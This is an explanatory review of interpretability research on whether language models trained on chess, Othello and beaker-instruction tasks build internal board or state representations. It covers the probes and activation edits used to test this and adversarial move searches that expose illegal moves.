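RAP needs a program that tracks the true position, which is easy to provide in chess. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on Alchemy, a dataset of simple English instructions about beakers of coloured liquid, such as "throw out the orange beaker". Alchemy gives the starting contents of every beaker. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a language model already trained on general text, to predict the next instruction from the starting contents and the instructions so far.

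They added the true current state to the training data in two ways. In multitask learning, the model learned to write out either the next instruction or the contents of all the beakers. In "randomly added state", the closer relative of RAP, it sometimes had to write the contents first and then the instruction. Neither model received the current state at test time. The results were:

| Model | All beakers correct | Single beaker correct | Next instruction possible |
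|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48% |
| Multitask learning | 57.8% | 92.2% | 70% |
| Randomly added state | 49.3% | 90.1% | 74% |

The last column comes from 100 test cases in which the model chose among 100 candidate instructions, some of them impossible given what was in the beakers. Choosing at random would score about 46%, so the model trained only on instructions did no better than chance. But a linear probe had read the contents of single beakers correctly from such a model 75% of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that even if the model has learned the state, it most likely doesn't use it to choose the next instruction. The figures in the first two columns may not be directly comparable, because the baseline figures come from that probe, while the other two models wrote their answers directly.

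The comparison bears on the two explanations for RAP because, in multitask learning, the state never appears as context for predicting an instruction and so can't serve as a shortcut. Valid instructions still rose from 48% to 70%, which suggests that direct supervision can account for much of the improvement. The further rise to 74% is too small to mean much with 100 cases. Such supervision doesn't always help, though. In a later chess experiment, training a model jointly with a board probe barely increased how often its moves were legal.

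Most real text comes without a record of the true state, so Toshniwal (2022) used imperfect labels from another program in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, the thesis that also contains the beaker experiments. The program marked which earlier person or thing a word such as "he" referred to, and Toshniwal trained GPT-2 on novels with some of these labels inserted. The test, LAMBADA, is to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read more than the final sentence. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.3%, mostly on nouns and names, while perplexity barely changed (4.59 to 4.58). The gain was much smaller than in chess or Alchemy, but it required no access to the true state.

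### Extra supervision or just more data?

Adding state information can also mean adding training data, and the extra data might help by itself. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, checked for this in chess. They trained general-purpose language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to choose the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, rates best. The input gave the current position as a text diagram or in FEN, a compact code for the board, so the models didn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

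All the models learned from 100,000 positions paired with their best moves. Some also learned from 200,000 examples of what Kim and colleagues call dynamics, which involve either writing out the board after a move or naming a legal move. A program can produce the answers to these tasks from the rules alone. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model, the extra tasks raised best-move accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6% with diagrams and from 19.9% to 22.3% with FEN. The two smaller models also improved when tested in the format they had trained on.

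To control for the amount of data, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B more best-move examples instead. With diagrams, its accuracy was 21.4% with 200,000 examples and 22.2% with 300,000. The mixture of 100,000 best-move examples and 200,000 rule-based dynamics examples reached 22.6%, so the dynamics examples helped about as much as the same number of additional best-move examples. Adding 200,000 examples about copying or rearranging the text of the board helped less, as did adding 200,000 about fixed facts such as how many pieces each side had.

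This supports the idea that a model can learn something useful from information about how moves change the board, beyond the effect of training on more text. It doesn't show that the models became better at tracking a game over many moves. Kim and colleagues found that training on the dynamics tasks with diagrams made models' commentary on chess positions more accurate, but the trained models also wrote more illegal move sequences than the original model. They also described longer continuations, which gave them more chances to lose track of the board.

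## Is there a board inside the network, and does the model use it?

Toshniwal and colleagues examined only their models' predictions. Their prompt probes added only a token to the input, and they trained no classifier on the network's activations. Some later papers describe the work differently. Walker and Lyons, for example, mention its "probes of the internal board state". Li, Hopkins and colleagues took the chess study as their starting point in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), and they note that the earlier work did not explore internal representations.

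The scores therefore don't show whether the network represents the whole board as it processes a game or works out only what each prompt requires. Even if it does represent the board, its predictions might not depend on that representation.

### Answers computed on demand

A model could answer the prompt f1 by tracing the piece on f1 and checking its path, without representing the rest of the board. It could answer as well as a model that tracked every square.

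Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that general-purpose language models do something like this with text. Their test describes the contents of seven boxes, adds, removes or moves some objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at the last word. One predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether the object was in the box just named. In CodeLlama-13B, the first kind was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. The second was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model had represented what was in the named box without computing where everything else was. Further probes found no sign that it updated the contents step by step, either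 from sentence to sentence or from layer to layer.

This strategy may be harder to use in chess. Tang and colleagues suspect that it works for boxes because the text names each object whenever it moves, whereas a UCI move names only squares. A chess model must also predict a starting square before any prompt has singled out a piece, and a good prediction depends on many pieces. Probes on the activations can test whether the network represents the whole board at that point.

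### Finding and editing a board in Othello

Li and colleagues first tried this in Othello, a simpler game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

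Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than they did on a network with random weights. A small neural network used as the probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

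Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Since "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, a single linear probe can't convert one labelling to the other. With the new labels, linear probes got 99.6% of squares right, up from about 75%. Adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough to edit the board, with an average of 0.10 errors.

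Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal, so a simpler method may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses more than one method.

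*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate was 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. A linear transformation could also map one model's activations closely onto another's, with average similarities of 69% to 97%. This suggests that different models learn similar things, but it is weaker evidence for a board than an intervention would be. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their moves in random games were still illegal, so what they shared may have been much less than a correct board.

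### A chess model with an editable board

The successful Othello edits all involved a model trained on random games, and the same techniques had worked poorly on a model trained on a much smaller set of human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether more human games would help. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games from Lichess, which they read one character at a time as PGN text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

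Linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the six piece types in either colour, giving 13 possibilities. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained separate sets of probes for White's moves and Black's moves. The best probes on the 16-layer model got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 74.7% for the same network with random weights. They were accurate on pieces as well as on empty squares, which always make up at least half the board. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false detections, was at least 0.98 for every type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 with random weights.

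The intervention erased a piece that the model was about to move:

1. The model predicts a move, such as a white pawn going from c2 to c3.
2. The experimenter removes that pawn from a copy of the board.
3. The experimenter subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged.
4. The model produces five moves, and a program checks whether they are legal on the altered board.

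At each edited layer, step 3 is

$$x' = x - \alpha p$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations, $p$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Over 5,000 positions, the share of moves legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. An edit could therefore score well just by discouraging the model from moving that piece, without making it treat the square as empty. The legal-move rate on the original board suggests the edit did more than that. It fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the model moved other pieces onto the square that was now supposed to be empty. If the 85.4% describes the same moves as the legal-move rate on the board without the piece, at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone. As a side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns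 less distinct to the probes.

Karvonen found that the activations also contain an estimate of the players' skill. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the larger model's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Some of its weak play in strange positions may therefore have been imitation of weak players. Imitation doesn't explain illegal moves, because weak players' recorded moves are legal too.

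PGN files record moves in SAN, so the training data for Karvonen's model identified the type of piece moving, much like the data for the AP models. His results show that a network can learn an editable board from human games, but they don't show that it would do so without piece letters.

### A collection of small rules

The Othello edits show that the network's representation of the board affects its moves, but they don't show how it computes the board or the moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. They also found 610 neurons that almost perfectly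 detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for these neurons by fitting a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the contents of the squares and the latest move. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value. For squares outside the centre, this happened in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal and 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe,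 but switching them off usually left the move's probability above that threshold, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute too.

These findings are compatible with the network having a board. Many of the rules depend on which squares are "mine", "yours" or empty, so they need some representation of the board. An eight-layer transformer can't apply 60 moves one after another, and a reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that even an orderly program would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel. The findings do give a reason to expect occasional failures, because rules that are usually right can produce very few errors in ordinary games and still go wrong in rare positions.

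### Why legal moves can mislead

A model can also have high legal-move accuracy without representing the board at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect-4 with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

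Vafa and colleagues propose testing longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were possible, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map reconstructed from the models' predictions contained impossible streets, and the models often failed to find a route after a detour. In Othello, detours caused a model trained on championship games to fail, but not one trained on random games.

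Choosing a legal square in chess is much harder than choosing a column in this Connect-4 game, so random guessing can't explain the 2022 scores. But those scores come only from human games, so they leave out positions that people rarely reach.

### Leading chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately searched for such positions. They used the 2022 tokeniser and a network the same size as the main 2022 model, and trained 24 versions on human, engine and random games. One of the training sets was 500,000 games from Millionbase, the source of the 2022 data.

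In each test, a program played White against the model, making only legal moves and starting from ten moves taken from a training game. In the strongest attack, the program tried every legal move and chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model's top prediction was illegal or if it wrongly predicted that the game was over. Illegal moves accounted for most successes in almost all cases, though false endings made up about half for one model trained on random games.

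The model trained on Millionbase games in the usual way made legal moves 96.4% of the time on ordinary test games, but a variant of this attack succeeded in all 1,000 games. The model trained on 16 million Lichess games made legal moves 99.85% of the time, and the original attack succeeded against it in about 39% of games. This rose to 67% when games started with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% when they started with 60. Even an opponent that moved at random caused a failure in half the games after 60 random opening moves, compared with 11% after familiar openings. Much of the model's apparent reliability therefore depended on positions like those in its training games.

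A model trained to predict all legal continuations, rather than just the move played, had the highest share of legal moves, at 99.98%. The variant attack still succeeded against it in 95% of games. That figure probably overstates its weakness in games of normal length, because many models trained this way did not fail until the game passed 150 moves, the maximum game length in their training data, and then failed suddenly.

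### Adding a board probe during training

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to predict the next token and the board at the same time, using a linear probe on the last layer. The table compares these models with ones trained only to predict the next token, for which the researchers trained the probe afterwards. The last column leaves out squares the probe correctly read as empty.

| Training games | Board probe during training | Legal moves | Pieces read correctly |
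|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (Millionbase) | no | 96.40% | 74.7% |
| 500,000 (Millionbase) | yes | 96.38% | 96.8% |
| 16 million (Lichess) | no | 99.85% | 91.8% |
| 16 million (Lichess) | yes | 99.83% | 99.99% |

Joint training made the board much easier to read but didn't increase the share of legal moves. That share was slightly lower with the joint probe in 11 of 12 comparisons across all the datasets and training methods. Attacks succeeded only a little less often, with the success rate against the Lichess model falling from about 39% to 35%. In RAP training, a piece letter makes locating a piece part of next-token prediction. A joint probe instead adds a separate output, which the network can learn to produce without using the same information to choose moves.

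Balogh and Jelasity found other signs of this separation. One attack chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. It beat the Lichess model in only about 6% of games, fewer than random moves did. When the model did make an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board only 19% of the time.

They also calculated which change to the last layer's activations would most improve the probe's reading of the board and which would most improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model. They concluded that in most of the models, the board the probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next token.

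### Reconciling the chess results

This seems to contradict Karvonen, but the two experiments examined different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while Karvonen's successful edits were mostly to middle layers. He also edited one layer at a time in the eight-layer model:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
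| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

With no edit, the figure was 41.0%. Erasing a piece therefore had a large effect at the fifth layer and almost none at the last, probably because the network had already used the board to choose its move. So even in Karvonen's model, a board read from the last layer seems to have little influence on the prediction. Balogh and Jelasity's result is compatible with a network that uses its board in earlier layers.

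Balogh and Jelasity also used different labels, marking pieces as white or black regardless of who was to move. Such labels had caused linear probes to fail in Othello. The effect in chess seems smaller, since their probe on the Lichess model got 97.0% of all squares right. Its error rate was still about seven times that of Karvonen's probe, although the layer and notation also differed. An attack designed to fool this probe may therefore exploit the probe's own weaknesses without affecting what the network uses. Probe error is a less likely explanation for the joint-training result, because those probes were almost perfect on the larger datasets. But that result shows only that adding a board to the last layer doesn't help, and supervising a middle layer might have a different effect.

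Both experiments support the claim that networks trained only on moves contain a lot of information about the whole board. Balogh and Jelasity's probes found this information in models trained on plain UCI, at the end of a move, before any prompt had singled out a piece. The 2022 scores are therefore unlikely to be explained entirely by models working out a piece's position only when prompted about it. In the Millionbase model, the one most similar to the 2022 models, the probe misread about a quarter of the pieces, though a middle layer might represent the board more accurately.

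The evidence that a chess model uses an internal board comes from Karvonen's PGN model. Neither experiment edited a middle layer of a model trained on plain UCI, so whether the 2022 models used a board in the same way remains untested. The failures under attack are visible in the models' own moves, so they don't depend on any probe. Even if these networks use an internal board, it isn't accurate enough, or they don't use it consistently enough, to keep their moves legal in unfamiliar positions.
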